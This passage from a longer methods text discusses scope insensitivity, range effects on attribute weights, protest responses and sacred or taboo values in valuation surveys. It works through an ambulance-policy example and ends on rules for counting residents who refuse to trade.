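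There are several innocent reasons for a low elasticity besides diminishing value. People may doubt that a government could deliver a very large programme. They may assume that protecting a habitat for two endangered species will also protect the other three that live there. Or they may want some of a good but not a lot. For example, Heberlein and colleagues surveyed property owners in northern Wisconsin, which then had about 200 wolves, about populations of 300 and 800. Someone could easily welcome 300 wolves but dread having 800. These explanations are all plausible, but an analyst who can choose among them after seeing the data can excuse almost any result. The survey should ask about them directly, for instance whether respondents believed that the larger programme would work.

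### Whether the parts add up

The longest-running argument over the adding-up test concerns a river system and lake in Oklahoma. David Chapman and colleagues valued a clean-up there in a 2009 expert report for a lawsuit. Desvousges, Mathews and Train argued in 2012 that the survey values in that report rose too little with scope. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critics had misread the scenarios and used criteria that did not apply to the study.

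Meanwhile the critics ran an adapted version of the survey. In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) split the clean-up into four steps and had separate groups value each step and the whole package. On a cautious estimate of the mean, the values of the four steps added up to $610, but the whole package was valued at $201. They concluded that either the method had not drawn out truthful answers or people's true preferences do not fit standard economic theory.

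Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, objects that the survey did not ask people to imagine having paid for the earlier steps. Without that condition, economic theory predicts that the parts will add up to more than the whole. Desvousges and colleagues answer that they told respondents about the earlier steps, and that the effect of having less money to spend was too small to matter. Whitehead says that they have not shared the survey's wording, which would show exactly what respondents read. Desvousges and colleagues also argue, correctly, that if the parts are allowed to exceed the whole, any survey with too little response to scope will pass.

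Whitehead also objects that the data are poor. The share of people willing to pay for the whole package rose from 61 per cent at $45 to 69 per cent at $80, when it should have fallen. Only about 29 people faced each price, so the rise could easily be chance. Whitehead tried three other ways of estimating the values, and in two of them the difference between the parts and the whole was not statistically significant.

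Desvousges and colleagues found mistakes in this reanalysis. For example, Whitehead had added up the medians of the four parts, but the sum of medians is generally not the median of the sum. In another calculation, Whitehead had concluded that the difference was not significant because two confidence intervals overlapped, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference. Desvousges and colleagues also examined 15 data sets from Whitehead's own papers, and in 12 of them support was higher at some price than at a lower one.

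In the 2024 reply, Whitehead concedes the mistake about overlapping intervals but argues that the original intervals were also too narrow. In one recalculated model, the package is worth about $435 and the parts $1,114, and the 95 per cent interval for the package is $234 to $2,062. Because that interval includes $1,114, Whitehead says the data cannot reject adding up. But such a wide interval is not evidence that the parts do add up. Whitehead's broader conclusion that these data are too weak for any such test is more convincing. A blog post from November 2025, *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation*, sides with Desvousges and colleagues but does not discuss the 2024 reply.

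Both sides had an interest in the outcome. According to Whitehead, BP funded the 2015 study after its Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Whitehead consulted for the State of Florida on the damage from the spill.

Critics have shown that stated values can be almost unrelated to quantity, and that passing a simple scope test is weak evidence that the values are the right size. Defenders have shown that careful surveys usually find higher values for more of a good. Nobody has yet run an adding-up test on a public good with a sample and a questionnaire that both sides accept. Such a test may be hard to run because respondents have to imagine having already received and paid for one part of the good. Carson's 2012 article also points out that students failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza, so people may value parts and wholes inconsistently even when they know the goods well. Surveys are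 therefore not solely to blame, but an analyst who needs a single value per unit still doesn't have one.

### When importance ignores the range

Scope insensitivity also affects surveys that leave out money. When the range of the options on a rescaled objective narrows, the objective's weight should shrink in proportion, but many people don't adjust their answers that much.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured how much people adjust their weights to an attribute's range, using an index that is 0 if they ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that von Nitzsch and Weber's results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Monat also reports that Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found no response to the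 range in five of six experiments.

The method used to elicit weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. Direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the index. Swing weights, for which people judge the importance of going from an attribute's worst level to its best, scored 0.62. Questions about specific trade-offs scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

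In Monat's example, a car buyer puts 70 per cent of the weight on price and 10 per cent each on fuel economy, performance and style. The Accord costs $16,100 and the Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is better on everything else. Rescaling turns the $200 difference into the full ten points for price, so the Cavalier wins by 7.0 to 3.0. With weights fully adjusted for the ranges, the Accord wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights Monat lists for an index of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94, so a partial adjustment can rank the wrong option first.

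People who ignore the range may not be confused. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found the same pattern when students judged apartments and sites for gas plants. They suggest that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change it when the list of options changes. Someone who says that rent is very important may be thinking of rents across the whole city. In that case, the analyst makes the mistake by applying that answer to three apartments with nearly the same rent.

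In the ambulance case, this can change which policy is chosen. Suppose the survey shows speed and coverage each rising from 20 to 90, and residents say the two improvements are equally important. Then 70 points of speed are worth 70 points of coverage, so w is 0.50, which selects policy B.

Now suppose the designers show coverage going only from 20 to 55, while speed still goes from 20 to 90. Residents whose values fit the first answer, with each point worth the same, should now call the speed improvement twice as important. If they ignore the range and call the two equal again, the analyst will conclude that 70 points of speed are worth 35 points of coverage:

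70w = 35(1 − w), so w = 35/105 = 0.33

This is below the switch point of 0.389, so D wins. The designers doubled the apparent value of each point of coverage by showing a smaller improvement in it.

A partial adjustment might be enough. If residents called the speed improvement 1.62 times as important, which is 62 per cent of the way from equal to double, w would be about 0.45 and B would win. If they called it 1.12 times as important, or 12 per cent of the way, w would be 0.36 and D would win.

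A choice experiment can also hide scope insensitivity. The formula V = b₁ × speed + b₂ × coverage gives every point of coverage the same value, so the model's estimates rise in proportion to quantity even if people's values do not. Analysts can check for this by estimating a separate coefficient for each level of coverage. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and Kipperberg, 2021) extends scope elasticity to these surveys, so analysts can also judge whether a statistically significant response to quantity is large enough to matter.

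### Asking about the swing

Swing weighting states the range in the question. Residents imagine a policy that scores 20 on both speed and coverage, and say which they would rather raise to 90. They give that improvement 100 points and rate the other against it. If speed gets 100 and coverage 80, w is 100/180, or 0.56. A more direct method is to ask how far coverage would have to rise from 20 to make up for a fall in speed from 90 to 75. Someone who says 40 is trading 15 points of speed for 20 of coverage, which makes w 0.57.

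Both methods have faults. Fischer found that trade-off questions put more weight on the most important attribute than the other methods did. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found that swing weights are also subject to anchoring, meaning people stay too close to the number they start from. *A survey-based priority elicitation protocol for community-based resource allocation decisions* (2025) concludes that swing weighting may not suit resource allocation problems and proposes a different survey method. Swing weighting is still much better than asking for importance alone, but the council should treat its results as approximate.

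Describing the levels in numbers that people can judge also helps. Monat cites an experiment in which people responded more to the range when the attribute was easier to evaluate. "From 20 to 90 per cent of remote callers reached within 20 minutes" is therefore better than "from poor to good coverage".

The range should come from the Pareto front, so that residents judge differences the council can choose between. If designers include a bad policy with no remote coverage, the range grows to 90 points, although nobody has a reason to choose that policy. If engineers later find policies that change the range, the analysts should either convert the old weights into values per point before reusing them or repeat the question.

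Monat prefers to let people set the ends of each scale from their own experience and then give ordinary importance weights. This suits a single car buyer who knows the market, but it is harder in a public survey because each resident may have a different worst and best ambulance service in mind. The analyst would need to know both before combining the answers.

The council can also test for range insensitivity by asking each of three random groups to compare the same 70-point gain in speed with a different improvement in coverage, from 20 to 55, from 55 to 90, or from 20 to 90. If the first and third groups both say the coverage improvement is as important as the speed gain, residents may care little about coverage above 55. But if the second group says so too, diminishing value cannot be the reason, because each half of the coverage range would be worth as much as the whole. The council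 would then have no sound basis for taking w from any of the three groups.

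## Protest responses and sacred values

Some residents will reject the council's question instead of answering it. Suppose a survey asks what households would pay each year to replace ambulance policy E with policy B, and four people write $0. Ann doesn't care which policy the service runs. Ben wants B but has no money to spare. Carla also wants B, but thinks her taxes are already too high and that the council should find the money elsewhere. Dev thinks it is wrong to put a price on an ambulance.

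Ann and Ben have true zeros, because neither would give up anything for the service. Carla's and Dev's answers are protest responses, which reject the question or its terms instead of reporting a value. Carla objects to the means of payment, so she might name a sum if the survey proposed a different means. Dev would object to any means of payment. An analyst who enters all four answers as zeros will record that Dev cares as little about the service as Ann does.

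Refusing to compare two policies also differs from being indifferent between them. A resident who is indifferent between A and B has compared them and finds them equally good, so one extra point of coverage for B should make them prefer B. The extra point would make no difference to a resident who refuses to compare the policies because they think the council should not trade some callers' safety for others'.

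### Finding the protesters

Researchers usually ask people who refuse to pay why they refused, then sort the answers. In the survey reported in *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 people refused to contribute to a fund for threatened birds and named no other sum. Of these, 37 per cent said they couldn't afford it and 32 per cent said they already gave to another cause, and the analysts counted both groups as true zeros. They counted the 11 per cent who said they wouldn't donate to any such fund as protesters. The sorting takes some judgement, since "I already give to another cause" may be a polite way to reject the question.

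Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, put the usual share of protesters at about 20 per cent. They cite a meta-analysis of 157 studies in which the share averaged 18 per cent and was as high as 59 per cent. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions of protest, as their own survey shows. They asked 1,335 people in Germany, mostly recruited through a university mailing list, how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated the animals better. Only 8.7 per cent gave a zero and a protest reason, but 32.3 per cent gave a protest reason for at least one answer, whatever sum they named. Most protesters had therefore offered some money, and a survey that asks only people who answer zero for their reasons would miss them.

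Of the reasons given by people who protested with a zero, 21 per cent were that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot regulate, and 13 per cent were that the government should deal with it. Many people also objected to how the survey had divided animal welfare into separate improvements. They wrote that they wouldn't pay for any single improvement but would gladly pay for a guarantee that the animals were treated well in every respect.

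Frey and Pirscher conclude that protesters are not confused or irrational, and that many have moral reasons. The second point is well supported. The first is less secure, because the researchers counted "I need more information" as a protest, and that reason made up 10 to 15 per cent of the protesters' answers. They also found hardly any true zeros, but their list of reasons did not include being unable to afford the payment, the most common reason in the bird survey. (Few people wrote it in the space for other reasons, though, and the extra cost of a box of eggs is small.)

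The protesters also differed in outlook. A latent class model divided the sample into five groups, two of which were especially likely to protest. One was mostly male, ate meat often and cared little about the environment. The other was altruistic and thought animal rights were important.

### What dropping them does to the estimate

The table shows the average extra payment that Frey and Pirscher found for each improvement, before and after they removed certain people.

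| Sample | Not killing male chicks | Space for pigs | Pain relief for piglets | Space for chickens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | €0.97 | €2.89 | €2.61 | €1.03 |
| Without protesters who answered zero | €1.01 | €3.09 | €2.82 | €1.07 |
| Without anyone who gave a protest reason | €1.02 | €3.01 | €2.78 | €1.04 |
| Without unusually high answers | €0.58 | €2.10 | €1.72 | €0.65 |

Removing protesters raises the averages by 1 to 8 per cent, while removing the unusually high answers cuts them by 27 to 40 per cent. Protesters can have a larger effect in other studies. Frey and Pirscher cite one in which including them raised willingness to pay by 46 per cent, and another in which protest was associated with lower payments.

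Dropping protesters also changes who is left in the sample. Suppose 60 of 100 residents live in the city and have a w of 0.5, while 40 live in remote districts and have a w of 0.2. The average is 0.38, which selects policy D. If 16 remote residents and 4 city residents protest, and they have the same values as their neighbours, dropping them raises the average to 0.41, which selects policy B. An analyst who sees only the 80 usable answers cannot detect this problem from the weights alone.

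When a survey asks about compensation, protesters often demand an enormous sum. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, gave 248 people short descriptions of plans, such as one that would lower electricity bills but increase deaths from childhood asthma. People who disliked a plan had to state the smallest saving that would make them approve of it. The researchers counted an answer as a protest if it was zero or absurdly high, or if it was blank and the person also rejected putting a dollar value on such a thing or said no payment would be enough. By this test, 46 per cent of responses to the potentially taboo plans were protests, compared with 12 per cent for four neutral plans.

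In a second experiment with 719 students, those who asked for $1,000 rated their willingness to accept the plan at 4.6 out of 10 on average, while those who asked for at least $10 million rated it at 1.4. The students seem to have used larger sums to express stronger disapproval, so analysts shouldn't treat the sums as prices.

Lichtenstein and her colleagues also wanted to separate moral refusal from confusion. People found the plans they disliked most among the easiest to think about, and reported anger and disgust more than complexity or missing information. Residents who leave a question blank because it confuses them need a better explanation, but those who find it simple and disgusting probably understood it already.

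### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

Psychologists have studied protests against pricing anything at all. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) defines a taboo trade-off as an explicit comparison or transaction that violates people's deep convictions about certain relationships and the values that come from them. It proposes that people run their relationships on four models: sharing within a community, ranking by authority, even exchange between equals, and market pricing. Comparisons within one model are fairly easy, but people take offence when someone values a thing that belongs to one model in the terms of another, above all when someone puts a market price on something communal.

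Most people would think something was wrong with a mother, as a parent, if she even tried to work out what sum would make up for the loss of her child. Cultures differ on which trade-offs are unacceptable to consider, so a question that is routine in one country can be offensive in another.

A sacred value is one that people say must not be traded for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes such values as having "infinite or transcendental significance" for a moral community. "Infinite" is misleading if taken literally, because a resident who gave remote coverage infinite weight relative to money would spend the region's whole budget on a tiny improvement, and hardly anyone wants that. The term "sacred" is more useful for describing which exchanges people reject than for describing how heavily they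 weight something.

Researchers distinguish three kinds of trade-off:

- A routine trade-off sets two ordinary values against each other, such as salary and the length of a commute.
- A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as safety at work against profit.
- A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one patient's life against another's.

For residents who see lives on both sides, trading speed for coverage is a tragic choice. Adding a tax to the survey makes some comparisons taboo as well. The council can avoid the taboo comparisons by leaving money out when the policies cost the same, but it can't remove the tragic choice by rewording the survey.

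Spash (2000), in *Ethical Motives and Charitable Contributions in Contingent Valuation*, complains that economists' model of behaviour leaves them bewildered by people who value the environment, can afford to pay for it and still bid zero. If Fiske and Tetlock are right, these people bid zero because they object to trading the environment for money.

### Outrage, difficulty and emotion

Tetlock and colleagues found that people can be condemned for merely considering a taboo trade-off. In one experiment, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs, while others read about an administrator who had to choose which of two boys would get a transplant. Participants approved of an administrator who easily chose the boy over the money, and of one who found it hard to choose between the two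 boys. They condemned an administrator who thought for a long time about the money, even if he then saved the boy. Considering such trade-offs also made participants want to reaffirm their own values, which the researchers call moral cleansing.

A survey respondent who expects the interviewer to judge her may refuse a trade-off that she would accept in private. It is unclear how many protest responses come from this concern and how many from conviction.

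Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, asked students at the University of Zurich to act as the decision maker. In a taboo case, they had to choose between flood protection for a village and a facelift for its square. In a tragic case, a company could afford either safer working conditions or less pollution. The routine case was a choice between two jobs. The first experiment had 84 participants and the second had 130. Higher numbers in the table mean more difficulty or stronger negative emotion, on scales up to 7 except where stated.

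| Trade-off | Difficulty, first experiment | Emotion, first experiment | Difficulty, second experiment | Emotion, second experiment (up to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.89 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 1.86 |
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.28 | 3.11 | 2.07 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 2.74 |

Students found the taboo choices easier than the routine ones but felt slightly worse about them, though the difference in emotion was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Tragic choices were both harder and more upsetting. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut, because people who notice it don't need to weigh anything else. That fits the results of Lichtenstein and her colleagues. But flood protection may have been an easy choice because it matters far more than a prettier square. On average, students rated the sacredness of flood protection at only 4.1 to 4.8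 out of 7.

If people do use such a shortcut, their answers set no upper limit on the weight, like those of a resident who always picks the faster ambulance policy. The answers may still look like excellent data because they are quick and consistent.

### When a better offer makes things worse

In the usual choice model, adding something good to an option can never make it less attractive. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this by surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the proposed compromises in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Absolutists, who said they would reject a compromise no matter how much it benefited their people, made up 46 per cent of the settlers,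 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version shown to some settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third added no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

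The added benefits reduced anger and support for violence among people who opposed the compromise without being absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions worked better, roughly halving the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust and cutting the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. Participants did not think the symbolic versions were any more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the deal doesn't explain the change.

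Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that an incentive can backfire, at least in what people say. The experiments can't show that no sum would be enough. Israel had about seven million people at the time, so a billion dollars a year came to about $140 each, and some participants may have felt insulted by the amount as well as by the idea. In an article from the Library of Social Science (2018), Atran reports that he and two colleagues found the same backfire in research that also covered Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. That widens the range of cultures, but a test by an independent group would be more persuasive.

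A council could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it offered remote residents a tax rebate for accepting policy A, those who think emergency care is a right might oppose the policy more strongly than they would without the rebate. An apology, or an equal sacrifice by the city, might do more to persuade them.

### Refusals that soften

Jonathan Baron and his colleagues study much the same thing, which they call protected values. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, this research suggests that people who hold such values often ignore quantity, for example by judging one abortion to be as bad as a hundred. It also suggests that these people think it matters who performs the act, and regard the prohibition as a moral obligation.

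Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that many of these refusals weaken under questioning. When asked for cases in which the benefits would justify breaking the rule, many people could think of some and then no longer called the value absolute. People were also more willing to accept a violation when the harm was small or unlikely and the benefit large. Ginges and colleagues note that, because people's minds are easy to change in laboratory studies, some have claimed that sacred values are merely "pseudosacred".

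This is good evidence that people who say "never, whatever the benefit" often overstate their view, perhaps because they haven't thought about extreme cases. A survey that treats their first answer as final will therefore count too many people as absolutists.

But people who accept an exception to a rule may still refuse to put a price on it. A resident who insists that the council must never close a remote ambulance station might agree to close it for a month if the crew were needed in an epidemic. That trade-off is tragic, because lives are at stake on both sides, and he could still reject any tax rebate for the same closure. A change of mind during an experiment also doesn't prove that the second answer is more sincere, since some people may give in because the researcher keeps pressing them. Ginges and colleagues point out that most of the laboratory studies used American students and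 unrealistic scenarios, whereas their own participants became more opposed when the offer improved.

### A penalty for taboo trade-offs

Many people dislike a taboo trade-off but will still make it if the terms are good enough. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, represent this reluctance by adding a term to the usual logit model. For a policy that affects patient deaths and health insurance premiums, the part of utility that analysts can explain becomes:

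V = b₁ × deaths + b₂ × premium + τ × T

T is 1 if the policy sacrifices lives for a lower premium compared with the alternative, and 0 otherwise. If people are averse to this trade, τ is negative. The penalty is the same however many lives or euros are involved, and it does not apply to paying more to save lives.

The researchers tested the model in the Netherlands in July 2023. In the main experiment, 708 people each made 14 choices between two insurance policies. The researchers estimated one penalty for policies that increased deaths and cut today's premium, and another for policies that increased both deaths and the premium but raised the premium less than the alternative did.

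| | Standard model | Model with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more deaths | −0.0399 | −0.0268 |
| €1 more on the monthly premium | −0.0202 | −0.0467 |
| Penalty when the premium falls | – | −0.946 |
| Penalty when the premium rises by less | – | −0.431 |
| Payment per month to prevent 1,000 deaths | €1.98 | €0.57 |

The standard model has no separate term for aversion to taboo trade-offs, so its coefficients for deaths and premiums also reflect that aversion. Its estimate of what people would pay to prevent deaths is about 3.5 times as high as that of the model with a separate term. In the latter model, avoiding a taboo trade-off is itself worth €20.26 a month (0.946 / 0.0467) when the premium falls and €9.23 when it rises by less.

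The difference can decide which policy wins. In an example from the paper, policy A cuts premiums by €5 and causes 5,000 more deaths, while policy B raises premiums by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. With the coefficients in the table, the penalty model predicts that 60 per cent of people will choose B. If an analyst removes the penalty and keeps the other coefficients, only 37 per cent are predicted to choose B. Anyone using the weights has to decide whether to include the penalty.

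The penalty improved the model's fit, but it may not measure moral discomfort alone. Respondents who looked only at which policy had fewer deaths, and ignored how many fewer, could also produce a large penalty, which would then be another sign of scope insensitivity. The larger penalty for cutting premiums fits the moral explanation, since taking a saving in exchange for lives looks worse than limiting an increase. But people may also care less about saving €5 than about avoiding a €5 rise.

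A latent class version found three groups. Avoiding the worse kind of taboo trade-off was worth about €38 a month to 31 per cent of people, about €17 to 52 per cent, and about €7 to the remaining 17 per cent, who cared most about cost. The researchers set a penalty to zero in any group where it came out positive and statistically significant, because a liking for taboo trade-offs contradicts the theory. This is apparently why the cost-conscious group has no estimate for the second penalty. The rule makes the results look more favourable to the theory than the raw answers were.

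The second experiment gave much weaker results. Smeele and colleagues asked 691 people about raising premiums to repair donor organs that were not good enough to transplant. The average penalty was tiny, at 0.017, and not statistically significant. Only one of four groups, 16 per cent of the sample, showed any aversion, and that was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The researchers suggest that organ transplants may be such a moral subject that single taboo trade-offs stand out less. That is possible, but so far only one of their two surveys clearly supports the model.

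The model also has a finite τ, so a large enough saving always outweighs the penalty. This fits people who are reluctant to make the trade, but not someone like Dev, who rejects it however large the saving.

### What forced choice hides

A survey that requires a choice can make people who refuse to trade appear to have preferences. The best-known case is the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Players choose who dies by deciding whether the car stays on course or swerves. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare the young over the old and people of high status over people of low status. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than of sparing the old, so the young survived in about three-quarters of those choices.

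Players could not say that age should make no difference. Suppose half of them believe this and pick at random because the game requires a choice, while the other half always save the young. The young will then survive in 25 + 50 = 75 per cent of cases. The figure would be the same if every player favoured the young three times out of four. A car maker who saw only this figure could not tell whether half the public rejects discrimination by age or nearly everyone accepts it to some degree.

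*Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added an option missing from the original study, which was to say that the car should treat the two sides equally. Most people chose it for characteristics such as age, sex and status. People who have to choose do lean towards the young, as the original data showed, but most apparently don't want a car to act on such preferences.

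Equal treatment is also an attractive answer because respondents can choose it without giving anything up. It doesn't specify what the car should do when it can't avoid hitting somebody. The car might stay in its lane or choose at random. When one group is larger, equal treatment could mean giving both groups the same chance, or counting every person equally and saving the larger group. Researchers could ask a follow-up question to find out which rule people have in mind.

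Choice experiments on public policy have the same weakness. For *‘It’s not like any survey I’ve ever seen before’*, Macknight and Medvecky (2021) invited residents of New Zealand's Otago Peninsula to help design a survey on managing local wildlife, then watched them try it. Although the residents had chosen the method and the attributes themselves, the survey still baffled them. Macknight and Medvecky argue that such surveys are built on the assumption that trade-offs are necessary, which some participants questioned.

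Letting people keep the present policy, as Smeele and colleagues did in their organ survey, only partly solves the problem. The present policy contains a trade-off too, and someone who picks it may like it, distrust change or object to the question. The ambulance survey should therefore offer "these are equally good" and "I don't think the council should make this trade" as separate answers, and ask anyone who picks the second for a reason. Some people will give the second answer to avoid a difficult question, but their reasons should help distinguish them from people who object on principle.

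## How a refusal to trade should count

Suppose 20 of 100 residents tick "I don't think the council should make this trade", and their written reasons show that they object on principle. The council still has to run its ambulances, so an official might argue as follows:

1. Every policy on the Pareto front gives up some of one objective for some of another.
2. The council must adopt one policy.
3. So the council will make a trade, whatever residents say.
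4. So a refusal to trade carries no information about which policy to adopt, and analysts may drop it.

The ecological economist Robert Costanza defends something close to the first three steps. In a paper on environmental assessment, he argues that anyone who chooses between alternatives must value the chosen one more highly (Costanza 2006). The further step of discarding the refusals is much weaker.

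### What necessity proves

Whether a policy gives something up depends on what it is compared with. B, at (75, 55), is 15 points slower than A, but it improves both scores over E, the service's current policy, at (60, 50). A resident who refuses to make either city or remote callers worse off than they are today can therefore accept B, but must reject A, C and D. Costanza concedes that a "win-win" solution needs no valuation, and moving from E to B is such a solution.

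The front also depends on the budget. A resident who won't choose between speed and coverage may think the council should buy more ambulances, though this can be wishful thinking. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president and choose between cuts to two programmes. When people regarded both programmes as protected from trade-offs, they said in 23 per cent of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent when they regarded neither as protected.

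The second step is hard to dispute for an ambulance service, because postponing the decision keeps E running. It fails for something nobody has to build, such as a dam, because people who refuse the trade can leave the valley alone.

The word "trade" in the third step can mean that some callers get less so that others get more, or that somebody judged the gain to be worth the loss. A forced choice guarantees a trade in the first sense but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (revised in 2025) discusses *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Her choice doesn't show that she valued one child more, let alone by how much. Similarly, if the council drew lots between B and D, an analyst could work out which exchange rates fit the result,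 but that wouldn't show that anyone held them.

People who deliberate together may not think in exchange rates either. In *What does value pluralism mean in practice?*, Isacs, Kenter and colleagues (2023) studied citizens and politicians on the Swedish west coast as they discussed marine issues. Participants tried to avoid moral conflicts, showed anguish when they couldn't, and looked for compromises. The researchers conclude that participants did not make their choices through rational trade-offs. This is good evidence about how the participants reasoned, but a compromise can still leave somebody worse off.

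Even if some loss is unavoidable, residents can object to some losses and accept others. Someone who says that remote coverage must never be below 60 rejects A, B and E but accepts C or D. A refusal is useless for choosing between policies only if it counts equally against all of them, as it would for a resident who thinks no caller should ever have to wait. The official's conclusion is right about that resident but wrong about residents whose refusals favor some policies over others, and the council can't tell them apart without asking.

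Some refusals to trade concern what may be done to people. *Conceptions of Value in Environmental Decision-Making* (O'Neill and Spash, 2000), a brief on the themes of a workshop, describes ethical views that forbid certain actions even when they would raise total welfare. Other refusals concern who owes what to whom. In one survey about paying farmers to protect wildlife, a respondent compared the farmers to a company dumping chemicals in a river and asked why the public should pay them. The respondent may have valued the wildlife highly, but rejected the assumption that farmers were entitled to harm it.

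People can also accept a burden but refuse payment for it. O'Neill and Spash report a Swiss survey in which 50.8 per cent of respondents would accept a waste repository in their community. When the researchers added compensation for all residents, support fell to 24.6 per cent. An analyst who saw only the second result would underestimate by about half how many people would accept the repository without payment.

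### Incommensurable values

Some philosophers think that a refusal to compare two things can be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two goods incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, argues that some costs and benefits are incommensurable in many settings where analysts use cost-benefit analysis.

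Joseph Raz and Elizabeth Anderson go further and argue that some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang 2001) sets out both arguments and rejects them. Raz starts from the indignation most people would feel if offered cash to end a friendship. He thinks this reaction expresses a belief that friendship and money can't be compared, and that only people who hold this belief are capable of friendship. The same people may move away from a friend for a better-paid job, because the move lacks the symbolic meaning of a direct sale.

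Anderson holds that a thing's value consists in the attitudes it is rational to take towards it. On this view, if comparing two goods serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is better. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what they owe each person, and would have no use for a scale that measured both.

Chang replies to Raz that a good friend can surely believe that friendship is worth more than a dollar. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable doesn't express any special regard for friends. A belief that friendship is far better than money explains the indignation more simply. Against Anderson, Chang argues that a comparison needs neither a common unit nor a duty to maximise anything. For example, one friendship is better than another if it is at least as good in every respect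 and better in one.

These replies are persuasive, and they make it risky to infer from a refusal that two policies can't be compared. But they don't help the official, because people who can compare things without a common unit can rank B above A without having any rate of exchange between speed and coverage. Jonathan Aldred similarly argues that rough equality between goods is too weak a comparison to support cost-benefit analysis.

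A rough comparison can still narrow the choice. Suppose a resident can say only that w, the weight on speed, is between 0.3 and 0.5. B beats A and C at every weight in that range, so the resident can reject both. B beats D in part of the range and loses to it in the rest. The encyclopedia describes one theory of rational choice on which an option is justified as long as no alternative is better. On that theory, the council could choose either B or D.

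If the council leaves B and D unranked, though, it might replace D with a slightly worse version of B, and later replace that with a slightly worse version of D. Each switch would look acceptable, but the original policy would dominate the final one. A fixed weight would prevent this. So would a commitment to stand by the earlier decision unless the council openly repudiates it, which is roughly what the philosopher John Broome recommends.

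### When one person's refusal decides everything

Baron and Leshner raise two problems with respecting absolute values. If one person says that a forest has infinite value, the average value is infinite, whatever everyone else says. And if other people hold conflicting absolute values, for example about health care that the same money would buy, no decision is possible.

The severity of the first problem depends on what analysts average. Suppose 99 residents think a point of coverage is worth 1.25 points of speed, which makes w 0.444 and selects B. If one more resident says 1,000, the average rises to about 11.2 points and the council picks D, though an answer of 34 would have been enough. But if the analysts convert each answer to w before averaging, the same resident only lowers w from 0.444 to 0.440, and B still wins. It would take 13 such residents in 100 to change the result to D. The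 danger of a dictator is therefore a poor reason to drop the person, because analysts can avoid it by not averaging numbers that have no upper limit.

Conflicts between absolute values are harder to deal with, but Baron and Leshner's experiment on spending cuts suggests that people will often accept a trade-off between them. When both programmes were protected, people said in only 7 per cent of cases that cutting either would be wrong, and in 66 per cent they did not object to cutting one to save the other. In that experiment, though, the same person held both values. A council may face city residents who won't give up speed and remote residents who won't give up coverage. Baron and Leshner say that conflicts between different people's values need further study.

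Their evidence that refusals soften under questioning is mixed. In one experiment, asking for counterexamples reduced the share of values that people treated as absolute from 48 to 34 per cent. In another, the overall share fell only from 57 to 54 per cent, which was not statistically significant. When people named an exception to a value they had called absolute, they usually gave it up for more of the same thing, such as sacrificing one species to save others (20 exceptions, compared with nine that involved a different good). Questioning will probably shrink the group of refusers, but the council will still need a rule for those who remain.

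### Four ways to represent a refusal

Analysts can drop the refusers, give their objective a very large weight, rank the objectives in strict order, or set a floor that policies must meet. The table applies these rules, with some variations, to the ambulance policies. Where a rule also needs an ordinary weight, w is 0.50.

| Rule | Policies that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the refusers | All | B |
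| Value a point of coverage at 100 points of speed | All | D |
| Strict priority for coverage | All | D |
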